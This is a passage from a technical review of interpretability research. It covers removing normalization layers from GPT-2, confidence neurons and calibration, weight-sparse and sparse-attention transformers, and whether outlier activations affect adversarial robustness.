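Baroni and colleagues' control avoids this problem. The following losses are for text from the Pile, a large collection of writing and code, after they filtered out passages containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned control | Without normalization | Increase over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 0.065 |
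| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 0.063 |
| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 0.009 |
| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 0.017 |

Baroni and colleagues report that removing normalization raised the loss by 0.03 to 0.10, but they compare against the best model in each row of their table, which is always the original. Their figure therefore includes the increase from fine-tuning on OpenWebText, which accounts for about nine tenths of the total in GPT-2 Large. Compared with the fine-tuned control, removing normalization raised the loss by 0.009 to 0.065, or perplexity by about 1 to 7 percent.

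Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap to the control, so Baroni and colleagues infer that normalization provides a small, lasting benefit. But Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, gradually removed all the normalization layers together instead of switching them off one by one. Their GPT-2 Large without any normalization layers had a loss of 2.481 on the filtered text, lower than the control's 2.507. At least in that model, the gap may come from the removal procedure instead of the missing layers.

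Heimersheim roughly estimates that an increase in loss of just 0.05 is like shrinking GPT-2 Small by a fifth. Accuracy on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible of four endings, was only slightly lower without normalization, at 29.5 percent compared with 30.0 percent in the control. But guessing would give 25 percent, so GPT-2 Small had little accuracy to lose.

### Neurons that lower confidence

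Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, had already found one use that GPT-2 makes of its final normalization layer. A few neurons in the last feed-forward block have unusually large output weights but hardly favor any token over another. Baroni and colleagues call them confidence neurons. They work as follows:

1. The neuron becomes active and adds a large vector to the residual stream.
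2. This vector lies almost entirely in directions that the unembedding matrix multiplies by nearly zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768.
3. The residual stream becomes longer, so the final LayerNorm divides it by a larger number.
4. All the scores shrink by nearly the same factor, so confidence falls but the ranking of the tokens hardly changes, as with the dense latent in Gemma 2 2B that affects entropy.

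For example, suppose the vector has length 10 in the directions that the matrix reads. If a neuron adds 17.3 in a direction the matrix ignores, the total length becomes 20 and normalization halves every score. According to Qiu and colleagues, residual sinks work in much the same way, except that a small normalization weight scales them down.

Stolfo and colleagues tested the third step by setting a neuron's activation to its average, first with LayerNorm working normally and then with its divisor held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, this change affected the loss about equally in both cases. For six confidence neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed much, and sometimes most, of the effect. The team also found similar neurons in several other models, including Llama 2 7B.

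The neurons seem to limit the model's confidence in its predictions. One in GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss when the model is right, but prevents much larger losses when it is confidently wrong. In one web text, the model confidently but wrongly predicted that "Mes" would continue as "Mesotherapy", and the neuron reduced the resulting loss. When a passage repeats word for word, the model becomes very confident about what comes next, and the same neuron is active. Limiting its activation during the repeat to its average from the passage's first occurrence lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70 percent.

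Without normalization, the third step can't happen. Baroni and colleagues found the same three leading confidence neurons in all versions of GPT-2 Medium and fixed each one at its average activation. In the original, this lowered entropy by more than 3 percent but changed the loss by only about 0.1 percent. The effect was weaker in the control and disappeared in the model without normalization. The neurons in that model still had large output weights, but no later step could turn the added length into lower confidence.

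This harms interpretability as well as the model. From the small increase in loss, Heimersheim concluded that treating the divisors as constant probably doesn't hide important behavior. But Stolfo and colleagues point out that direct logit attribution would miss confidence neurons because it treats the divisors as constant. A researcher who studied only the simplified model would find neurons with large weights and no apparent purpose.

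### Calibration after the removal

Expected calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy, usually by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gaps. If a model is right on 75 percent of the predictions it makes with 80 percent confidence, that group has a gap of 5 points. Removing the normalization layers from GPT-2 Medium raised the error from 0.019 to 0.034, or from 1.9 to 3.4 points. (The paper prints 0.0019 for the original model, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020, so this must be a misprint.) The entropy of the model's predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53.

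These figures compare the modified model with the original, not with the control, so they don't show how much of the change comes from the removal. The results for GPT-2 XL do:

| GPT-2 XL | Loss | Entropy | Loss minus entropy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.542 | 2.396 | 0.146 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned control | 2.540 | 2.358 | 0.182 | 0.022 |
| Without normalization | 2.568 | 2.381 | 0.187 | 0.025 |

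In GPT-2 XL, removing normalization raised the calibration error by 0.003, while fine-tuning alone left it unchanged. But fine-tuning explains why the modified model is more confident than the original, since entropy was lowest in the control, which was fine-tuned with its normalization kept. Fine-tuning also caused most of the increase in the gap between loss and entropy. If all of a model's probabilities were accurate, its average loss would equal its average entropy, and a loss above the entropy is a sign of overconfidence. Removal therefore has a real but small effect on XL's calibration, and the effect hardly shows in the gap between loss and entropy.

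The disabled confidence neurons could explain the model's higher confidence, but they explain little of the increase in loss. In the control version of GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three confidence neurons gave the same entropy as removing normalization, about 2.785. But the loss of the two models still differed by about 0.06, close to the full increase caused by removing normalization. Baroni and colleagues suspect that attention and feed-forward blocks also handle uncertainty less well when the size of their inputs varies.

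### Three texts out of 10,000

On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without normalization had an average loss of 130.2, compared with 2.4 for the original and 2.5 for the control. Yet its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. Baroni and colleagues traced the difference to three of the 10,000 texts. If the texts are equally long, each of the three needs to have an average loss of about 426,000:

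$$\frac{3}{10{,}000}\times 426{,}000\approx 128$$

A single text with an average loss of 1.28 million would have the same effect. This is plausible because losses on individual tokens reached about 5 million.

The three texts are a court opinion, some Go code and a C++ header file. In each, the failure began where a tab, another line break or a form feed (the character that marks a new page) followed a line break. Baroni and colleagues report that these combinations were absent from the fine-tuning data. A tab alone doesn't cause the failure, since a sample of a million texts from the Pile contained over 4 million tabs. In the Go code, the loss jumped from 11 at one token to about 600,000 at the next and stayed in the thousands or higher for the tokens after that. The damage probably spread because later tokens attended to the damaged one.

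A loss of 5 million means the correct token's score was about 5 million below the highest one. The final LayerNorm would have made this practically impossible. In GPT-2 XL, its output before the learned weights are applied can't be longer than 40, the square root of the number of dimensions, so the scores can't grow without limit. When a constant divisor replaces LayerNorm's, a final vector 1,000 times too long produces scores 1,000 times too large.

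On unfiltered text, loss exceeded the control's by 0.03 in GPT-2 Small, 0.08 in Medium and 0.13 in Large, and XL failed. The gap therefore grew with model size, whereas on filtered text it was smaller in the two larger models than in the two smaller ones. The control went through the same fine-tuning and did not fail on any of the three texts, so the removal procedure must have caused XL's failure.

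Kanavalau and colleagues explain why the final normalization layer is especially hard to remove. With it in place, lengthening the final vector *h* leaves the scores unchanged, so training has no reason to do so. Without it, whenever the correct token has the highest score, the gradient of the loss satisfies

$$\langle \nabla_h L,\, h\rangle \le -(1-p)\,m < 0$$

where *p* is the probability of the correct token and *m* is its lead over the next-highest score. The negative sign means that a training step makes *h* longer. For example, doubling the scores (4, 2, 0) to (8, 4, 0) cuts the loss from 0.14 to 0.02 if the first token is correct. If the second is correct, the loss rises from 2.14 to 4.02. Pressure toward larger scores could thus be another source of overconfidence. In small models that Kanavalau and colleagues trained on children's stories, the scores did grow rapidly once the final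 normalization was gone.

Their remedy is an auxiliary loss that holds the final vector near a fixed size. Baroni and colleagues' auxiliary loss only keeps the tokens' vectors similar in size to one another, so they can all grow together. With the fixed target, GPT-2 XL without any normalization had a loss of 2.65 on the unfiltered Pile instead of 130, so catastrophic failure is avoidable. But its loss was still 0.18 higher than the control's on unfiltered text, compared with only 0.02 higher on filtered text, so unusual input remained a weak point.

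### How far the results carry over

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and even its largest version is small by current standards. Baroni and colleagues first concluded that normalization can't play a substantial role in language modeling, but the 2026 version of their paper, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, limits this claim to GPT-2 models. In their slides for the paper, they list as open questions whether the method works beyond GPT-2 XL and why the modified models are overconfident.

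Outliers could make it harder to remove normalization from newer models. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector is less than ten times longer than the others, and fine-tuning shrank that vector. The massive activations in Llama 2 7B are far more extreme, so a constant divisor suited to ordinary tokens would be much too small for the first token. Kanavalau and colleagues acknowledge not testing their method on outliers as large as those in modern models.

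Confidence neurons may also play a different role in other models. Their effect on the loss was much weaker in the largest GPT-2 models. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that in Llama 3 8B they have smaller output weights than other neurons, the opposite of GPT-2. Current chatbots are also trained further after they learn to predict text. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds that this training leaves the set of confidence neurons largely unchanged, so these neurons can't explain how it alters a model's confidence. Removing normalization from a chatbot could therefore harm its calibration more or less than it did in GPT-2.

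GPT-2 shows that a model can lose a working mechanism and fail on rare inputs while its loss on filtered text rises by less than 0.02. To test whether this happens in a newer model, researchers would need to include a control with the same fine-tuning and report calibration and the worst losses on unfiltered text as well as the average.

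## What does training for sparse, readable circuits cost?

Researchers removed GPT-2's normalization layers after training, but they can also train a model to be readable from the start by allowing very few connections between its parts, as OpenAI did with its weight-sparse transformers. The largest known drawback is compute. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) estimates that such a model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a standard model of similar ability. Making attention sparse in a finished model takes much less compute and raises average loss only slightly, but the published tests don't cover long texts, calibration or rare inputs.

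### Holding almost every weight at zero

In a standard, dense model, every neuron in a feed-forward block reads from and writes to every dimension of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues wanted each neuron to have only a few connections. They trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code, most of them with 8 layers and 2,048 dimensions. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough. The matrices started dense, and the researchers gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

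One component remained dense, a table that maps the current token directly to scores for the next one. With this table, the model doesn't have to use its few connections for common pairs of tokens.

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, then looked for the smallest part of the model that could do each one. This part is the task's circuit. They extracted it by pruning:

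1. Every node gets an on/off switch. A node is a neuron, one entry of a query, key or value, or a point where a block reads or writes one dimension of the residual stream.
2. Switching a node off fixes it at its average over the training data, which is mean ablation.
3. Training adjusts only the switches, to lower the task loss while keeping as few nodes on as possible.
4. The search stops at a task loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer. The size of the circuit is the number of nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

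Pruned models are often badly calibrated, so the researchers also rescale and shift the final scores.

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The nodes in a circuit were enough to perform the task on their own. They were also necessary, since switching off only those nodes severely damaged performance.

The circuit that selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key and the second's as a value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

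### Why size helps but doesn't solve the problem

At a fixed total number of parameters, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but raises the loss. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and lowers the loss. The larger model has fewer connections per neuron. A million connections average 100 per neuron across 10,000 neurons, but only 10 across 100,000. Training can also place those connections in more positions. Gao and colleagues tested models with 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights and up to 1.9 billion total parameters.

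Researchers could not keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge. More training data didn't help, because it lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

The compute problem may be harder to fix. AI chips are fast because they multiply large, dense blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't fit that pattern. On Nvidia's H100, the units for dense multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for all the other units. Gao and colleagues therefore think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the abilities of the best dense models. In *The Difference Between Activation Sparsity, Circuit Sparsity, and Weight Sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the need for special pretraining a downside, but one worth accepting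 because the circuits are so clean.

As Gao and colleagues reduced the number of nonzero weights, kurtosis, a common measure of outliers, rose in the final residual stream. They read this as a sign that fewer dimensions are active at once, which should make features clearer. Park and colleagues, however, treated high kurtosis as a problem for quantization. A change that helps interpretability could therefore make the model harder to quantize and so more expensive to run.

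### A sink that decides the answer

Some of these models have a learned sink in every head. Gao and colleagues report that these sinks made attention circuits cleaner without changing the loss much. In one circuit, the sink has a function beyond limiting a head's output when the head isn't needed.

The task is to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. The model does this in three steps:

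1. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three dimensions that mark it as a bracket.
2. A head in layer 2 has a query close to zero, so it attends equally to every token so far. It averages the bracket marks and writes the result to dimension 1249. A nested list has more open brackets, so its average is higher.
3. A head in layer 4 uses this average as its query. If the average is high, the scores of real tokens exceed the learned sink's score, and the head writes to dimension 1079, which favors two closing brackets. If the average is low, the sink absorbs the attention and the head outputs almost nothing.

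A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the last step needs the sink. Let each opening bracket have a mark of 1 and every other token a mark of 0, and call the average *m*. In the second head, give all *n* tokens the same score of 200*m* and a value of 1, and give the learned sink a score of 18. The head then outputs

$$o = \frac{n\,e^{200m}}{e^{18}+n\,e^{200m}}$$

| List | Tokens so far | Open brackets | Average *m* | Output with sink | Output without sink |
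|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 20 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.007 | 1 |
| Nested | 20 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.993 | 1 |
| Nested | 30 | 2 | 0.067 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Nested | 40 | 2 | 0.050 | 0.013 | 1 |

Deleting the sink removes *e*¹⁸ from the denominator, so the output is always 1. The head would then favor two closing brackets just as strongly for a flat list as for a nested one. The average still reaches the head, but it raises all the remaining scores equally, so softmax cancels it out without the sink's fixed score for comparison.

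By this calculation, deleting the sink from the trained model would ruin the circuit. But models trained without learned sinks have about the same average loss, so they probably make such comparisons another way, perhaps with a feed-forward block or by using a real token as the sink.

The circuit also predicts two mistakes, and Gao and colleagues found both in the full model. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list raises the average, so the model closes the list with two brackets. A long nested list lowers the average by diluting it. In the table, a nested list after 40 tokens has the same average as a flat list after 20, and the output falls from 0.993 to 0.013. When the researchers lengthened nested lists, the value in dimension 1249 fell and the model began to close them with one bracket.

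Dense models of similar ability make the same mistake on long lists, so sparse training didn't cause it, but did make it easy to predict. Average loss on ordinary code would give little warning of the mistake, because most lists are short.

But the three-step description is incomplete. Gao and colleagues removed some apparently redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They also left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 connections to the rest of the model.

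### Can pruning find a circuit that isn't there?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the smaller circuits. But pruning could also produce circuits that the original model didn't seem to use. One test counted "is" as the correct next word after a male name and "when" after a female name. A language model has no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning found about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95 percent accuracy. Choosing between "he" and "she", which a model does have reason to learn, took about 10 nodes.

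Normalization helps explain this result. Pruning removes most of what the blocks add to the residual stream, which shortens the final vector, and normalization then magnifies what is left. Suppose the final vector is (1, 10) and the first entry supports the right answer. RMSNorm turns that entry into 0.14. If pruning shrinks the second entry to 1, the first becomes 1 after normalization, seven times as strong, although the circuit adds no more to it than before. When Drori fixed the normalization divisors at their values in the original model, the circuits needed to reach the same task loss were much larger.

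Drori mostly used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation in the OpenAI study but may be less faithful. The 16-fold difference could remain under a stricter test, but its size might change. Drori criticizes the pruning method, and this criticism doesn't settle whether weight-sparse training itself makes models more readable.

The pruned circuits also omitted nodes whose removal badly damaged the original model. Many of these were active on most tokens and hard to interpret. Drori suspects that they work like a constant that keeps other values in their normal range, which is similar to the role massive activations seem to play. A search that rewards small circuits can easily leave out such a constant, especially if normalization makes up for its absence.

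*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) studies single weights without pruning. The researchers set one weight at a time to zero, recorded which predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 percent of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25 percent. They repeated this test on text that was not used to write the rule.

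| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M (dense) | 0.4% |

Weight-sparse training seems to make individual weights easier to understand, but at least 85 percent of the nonzero weights in both sparse models had no short rule that held up.

### Sparse attention in a finished model

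OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes getting around the compute problem by training more efficiently or by extracting sparse circuits from dense models. Gao and colleagues tried the second approach by training maps between the internal vectors of a sparse model and a dense one. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the maps to make the corresponding change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other type.

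Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead fine-tuned existing models so that information flows between far fewer pairs of tokens. They put a gate *A* on every attention edge, the link through which one token reads another. The gate is either open (1) or closed (0), and the query and key determine the probability that it is open:

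$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \Pr(A_{ij}=1)=\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)$$

Training is designed to minimize the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss below a chosen target. The pressure to close gates grows when the loss is below the target and eases when it is above.

| Model | Text length | Loss before | Loss after | Open edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 64 tokens | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
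| OLMo 7B | 512 tokens | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

In Draye and colleagues' experiments, perplexity rose by about 2 percent in GPT-2 and 5 percent in OLMo, so their claim that the models retain their original pretraining loss is only approximately true. The comparison lacks a control with the same fine-tuning but no pressure on the gates, so the extra training could have hidden some of the damage.

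The circuits became much simpler. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, 9 attention heads accounted for 90 percent of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across all the tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer edges. There was one exception. When the researchers ranked heads by their average importance over many examples, the sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original to choose a year later than one in the prompt.

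OLMo kept similar scores on several of the benchmarks its developers had used. The circuit tasks covered copying, working out which of two people receives an object, choosing a later year, and completing a function's documentation. These tasks measured how many parts of a model it uses to get an answer, so they provide little evidence of whether the model became less able. Draye and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test tasks that require dense or long-range attention. They don't report calibration or the worst losses on individual texts. Their texts were at most 512 tokens long, so their experiments also couldn't show whether performance fell at the lengths where gated attention made the largest difference to Qwen models.

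### What happens to the first token?

Draye and colleagues don't report how much attention the first token receives after fine-tuning, but the number of open gates gives a partial answer for GPT-2. A head has 2,080 possible edges in a 64-token text, including each token's edge to itself. If 0.22 percent are open, the average head has about 5 open edges, or 9 if the percentage also counts edges to later tokens, which GPT-2 can't use. A head would need 64 open edges for every token to read from the first one, so in an average head most tokens no longer receive anything from it.

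The same argument doesn't work for OLMo, because with 0.44 percent of edges open, each token has on average about one open edge per head, and that edge could lead to the first token.

The sink may survive even where the gate is closed, because the gate acts after softmax and doesn't redistribute the weight it blocks. The first token can therefore still absorb attention without passing anything on. In a head with 64 dimensions, softmax uses one eighth of the dot product of query and key. If this product is −8 for the first token and −48 for two others, the gate for the first token is open only 0.03 percent of the time. But softmax receives scores of −1, −6 and −6, and gives the first token 98.7 percent of the weight.

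A head in this model can switch itself off by closing all its gates, so it no longer needs a sink for that purpose. But the penalty counts only open gates, so it does not directly discourage a sink behind a closed one. Measuring the attention weights before the gates are applied would show whether the sinks faded, as they do in models trained with gated attention, or are only hidden in the final attention map.

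### Redundant links or useful computation?

Sparsity can remove computation that doesn't affect the output, or it can prevent a model from doing something useful. The bracket counter is an example of the first case. Its layer 2 head reads all 20 tokens, but only the two opening brackets have nonzero marks. If gates closed the other 18 edges and left the remaining weights at 1/20, the average would still be 0.10. If the head had to average 20 different numbers instead, every edge would matter.

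Draye and colleagues infer from the small rise in loss that much of the computation in attention is redundant. This is plausible for most edges in a given text. But the gates respond to the input, so an edge that is closed in one text can open in another, and the result doesn't mean that a model could do without 99.6 percent of its attention weights. In OpenAI's models, a missing weight is missing for every text, which may be one reason why weight sparsity harms performance so much more.

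The way Draye and colleagues trained their models also suggests that some of the closed edges were useful. In OLMo, the pressure to close gates kept rising while the loss stayed at its limit. If all the remaining edges had been redundant, the model could have closed them without affecting the loss.

The evidence of lost capacity is stronger for weight sparsity, because making a fixed-size model sparser raises its loss. A sparse model can match a dense one, but only with many more parameters and much more compute, so equal loss doesn't show that the removed connections were useless. Gao and colleagues also found that on harder tasks, sparse models still spread some concepts over several nodes that also serve other functions. They suggest that a small amount of such mixing may be an advantage.

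Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured a similar trade-off for active neurons. They trained 35 five-layer models on children's stories. In most of them, only the *K* most active neurons in each feed-forward block could pass on their values, and the block had *M* times as many neurons as the residual stream had dimensions. Their fitted formula for the loss is

$$L \approx 1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015}$$

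Cutting *K* from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 percent, which a block 2.3 times wider can offset. The paper presents this as a sign that highly sparse models may not have to sacrifice performance. But both models in that comparison are sparse, and to match the loss of a model with no limit on active neurons, the model studied most closely in the paper, with *K* = 8, needed a block eight times as wide.

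The extra width made neurons easier to understand. Given a description of a neuron in the sparse model, a language model could predict whether the neuron was active with 87 percent accuracy, compared with 61 percent for the dense model with equal loss and 50 percent for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues then trained a dense block to imitate a sparse one, and each dense neuron mixed the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. The dense block therefore looks more compressed than redundant. It stores many features in a small space, which makes it hard to read.

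Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits in dense models can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. This suggests that dense models are easier to interpret than they seem. If so, better analysis could provide some of the benefit of sparse training without its drawbacks.

A model may also become more readable without becoming sparser. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 3.6 million parameters on simple stories, with gates that passed only the *k* most relevant neurons and attention units. They minimized the sum of the model's losses with and without the gates, then removed the gates, leaving a standard transformer. Compared with the baseline, its circuits were more localized and its predictions not much worse, but its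 overall activity was higher. They conclude that specialization may matter more for interpretability than the number of inactive parts. Because the finished model can use all its parts again, its good performance doesn't show that the gates blocked only redundant computation. Comparing its loss with and without the gates would be more informative.

Comparing models token by token can reveal lost abilities. Gao and colleagues found that the tokens that are hard for sparse models are mostly hard for dense ones too, with a correlation about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random starting points. This makes it unlikely that sparse models with the same average loss as dense ones fail at a large class of ordinary predictions. But a correlation over many tokens can easily miss rare failures, like GPT-2 XL's failures on three texts after its normalization layers were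 removed.

A more direct test would vary how many tokens a model has to combine, for example by asking the sparse OLMo and a control with the same fine-tuning to average 5, 50 or 200 numbers. If the closed edges were redundant, the difference between the two models should stay roughly constant as the list grows. If sparsity prevents useful dense computation, the sparse model should fall further behind.

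## Are models less robust without massive activations?

Setting a trained model's outliers to zero makes it less robust, but also much less accurate, so it is hard to tell whether the outliers themselves made it robust. The main evidence comes from Fahradyan and colleagues, who studied adversarial robustness, a network's ability to give the right answer despite small changes an attacker makes to its input. Their theory applies better to residual sinks than to the massive activation at the first token. Other research suggests that attention sinks can themselves be a weakness.

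### How a large value could protect an input

The theory starts from networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron with weights *w* and bias *b* outputs zero when its input *x* makes *w* · *x* + *b* negative, and outputs *w* · *x* + *b* otherwise. The boundaries between these two cases, for all the neurons, divide the network's input space into regions. Within a region, the whole network is linear, so a small change to the input has a proportional effect on the output. When a change crosses a boundary, the network computes a different linear function.

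The distance from a vector *x* to a neuron's boundary is

$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Suppose a neuron has weights (0.6, 0.8) and no bias. The vector (1, −0.7) lies 0.04 from the neuron's boundary, so a tiny change could push it across. If the first entry is 1,000 instead of 1, the distance grows to 599.44.

Fahradyan and colleagues prove that one large entry can move a vector more than any chosen distance δ away from every boundary in a layer. Suppose the rest of the vector is shorter than η times the large entry *x*ₖ, where η is a number below 1. Then the entry is large enough if

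$$|x_k| > \max_i \frac{\delta\lVert w_i\rVert+|b_i|}{|w_{ik}|-\eta\lVert w_{i,-k}\rVert}$$

Here *w*ᵢₖ is the weight that neuron *i* gives to the large entry, and *w*ᵢ,₋ₖ contains the neuron's other weights. The denominator must be positive for every neuron. A second theorem extends the result to a whole network with residual connections, where the large entry passes through all the layers. The required size of the entry can grow exponentially with the network's depth, because each layer can enlarge the attacker's change.

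The condition on the weights is hard to meet. A neuron with weights (0, 1) gives the first entry no weight, so the vector in the example stays 0.7 from its boundary however large that entry becomes. If a neuron has 2,048 weights of equal size, the guarantee requires the large entry to be more than 45 times the length of the rest of the vector. Outliers in language models often have very small normalization weights, which makes the condition even harder to meet. But the condition is only sufficient, so a smaller outlier could still move a vector away from many boundaries.

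The proof also leaves out attention and normalization, as Fahradyan and colleagues acknowledge. Normalization could protect the model in a different way. Outlier-driven rescaling would shrink an attacker's changes along with the rest of the vector, so the next block would respond less to the attack, but also less to the text. If outliers help in this way, a gate might too.

Distance from the boundaries doesn't guarantee robustness either, because a linear function can be steep. Suppose the correct answer leads by 1 point and an attacker can reduce that lead by 1,000 points per unit of change to the input. A change of just over 0.001 then reverses the ranking without crossing a boundary. Fahradyan and colleagues prove only that large values can move inputs away from boundaries, and their evidence that this makes a network robust is experimental.

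### Do outliers and robustness appear together?

Researchers count the boundaries near an input with a measure called local complexity. They place 24 points close around the input, pass them through the network, and count the neurons whose boundary has points on both sides.

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) introduced the measure in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* to explain what they called delayed robustness. They kept training networks long after test accuracy had leveled off, and accuracy under attack rose late in training. Local complexity around the data fell at about the same time, as the boundaries moved toward the places where the network switches from one answer to another, which they called region migration.

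Fahradyan and colleagues also tracked outliers, measured as the sum of the three largest activations, in six networks: one that recognizes handwritten digits, a ResNet (a common image network), two vision transformers, a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, and Pythia 160M. In each, outliers grew as local complexity fell and accuracy under attack rose. The same pattern appeared in saved snapshots of Pythia 1.4B, but earlier in training. The attacks on the language models changed the token embeddings instead of the words, so a user who can only type text couldn't carry them out.

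Delayed robustness is disputed. Van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026), in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, attribute it to weak attacks and side effects of very long training. Humayun and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient of the loss to find a harmful change. After long training, the correct answer's score can exceed the other scores by so much that the gradient disappears. If it leads by 110, for example, each other answer contributes about 10⁻⁴⁸ to the softmax, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, so the network looks robust.

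When van den Beemt and colleagues scaled down the scores before attacking, or used a stronger set of attacks, their ResNets had almost no accuracy. Some digit networks stayed a little robust even against the stronger attacks, but only if their loss had become unstable during training.

Fahradyan and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by using AutoAttack, which combines several methods and is much less likely than PGD alone to overestimate robustness. But they allowed only tiny changes to the images. The attack radius for their ResNet was 0.0025, compared with 0.06 in van den Beemt and colleagues' experiments. Both results could be correct if the network withstands very small changes but not ones 24 times larger.

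In a stronger part of the objection, Van den Beemt and colleagues trace the late drop in local complexity in some digit networks to Adam, which can take overly large steps once the gradients become very small. The loss becomes unstable, and many neurons stop responding to any training example. Their boundaries are no longer near the data, so local complexity falls. With AMSGrad, a variant of Adam that prevents these oversized steps, local complexity didn't drop late in training and delayed robustness didn't appear.

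Fahradyan and colleagues also trained with Adam, so unstable training could have produced both the outliers and the drop in local complexity. Repeating their digit experiment with AMSGrad would show whether outliers and robustness still appear together when training is stable.

### What zeroing the outliers shows

Fahradyan and colleagues also set the largest activations in three trained models to zero and compared this with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen activations. Their main measure was consistency, the share of predictions, correct or not, that stay the same under attack.

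| Model | Values set to zero | Accuracy without attack | Consistency under attack | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | None | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
| | Largest 4 | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| | Random 4 | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| Small GPT | None | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| | Largest 4 | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| | Random 4 | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
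| | Largest 6 | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| | Random 6 | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

The most striking result comes from the small GPT, where zeroing four outliers cut consistency from 59 to 2 percent, while zeroing four random values left it at 57 percent. Zeroing the outliers also nearly quadrupled local complexity, as the theory predicts.

But the GPT's accuracy without any attack also fell, from 63 to 26 percent. A damaged model is easier to attack for reasons unrelated to boundaries. If damage changes the scores of its top two answers from 5 and 1 to 2.1 and 2, an attacker has to close a gap of only 0.1 instead of 4. Fahradyan and colleagues chose consistency because lower accuracy makes accuracy under attack hard to interpret, but these smaller gaps affect consistency too.

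Zeroing random values is a weak control because it barely damages the model. A better control would damage the GPT in some other way, perhaps by adding noise to its weights, until its accuracy also fell to 26 percent. If the damaged model then kept far more than 2 percent of its predictions under attack, the outliers would probably have a specific protective role. The vision transformer results hint at such a role, since the model lost 17 percent of its original accuracy but 45 percent of its consistency. But accuracy and consistency need not fall at the same rate, so a proper control is still needed.

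The digit network's outliers appear in the same positions for images of the same digit but in different positions for different digits, so zeroing them erases some of the information about which digit the image shows. When the researchers zeroed the dominant value entering the last layer, the number of regions in one slice of the input space rose from 3,083 to 4,558. This increase supports the geometric argument, but it can't show whether the network would need the outlier if it had learned to represent digits another way.

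Replacing the outliers with their averages would avoid most of the damage, as it did in Llama 2, but it wouldn't test the theory because the outliers would stay large. The test needs a comparison with a model that never developed outliers. Fahradyan and colleagues don't include one, although researchers have trained several that predict text about as well as standard models.

### Which outliers would matter?

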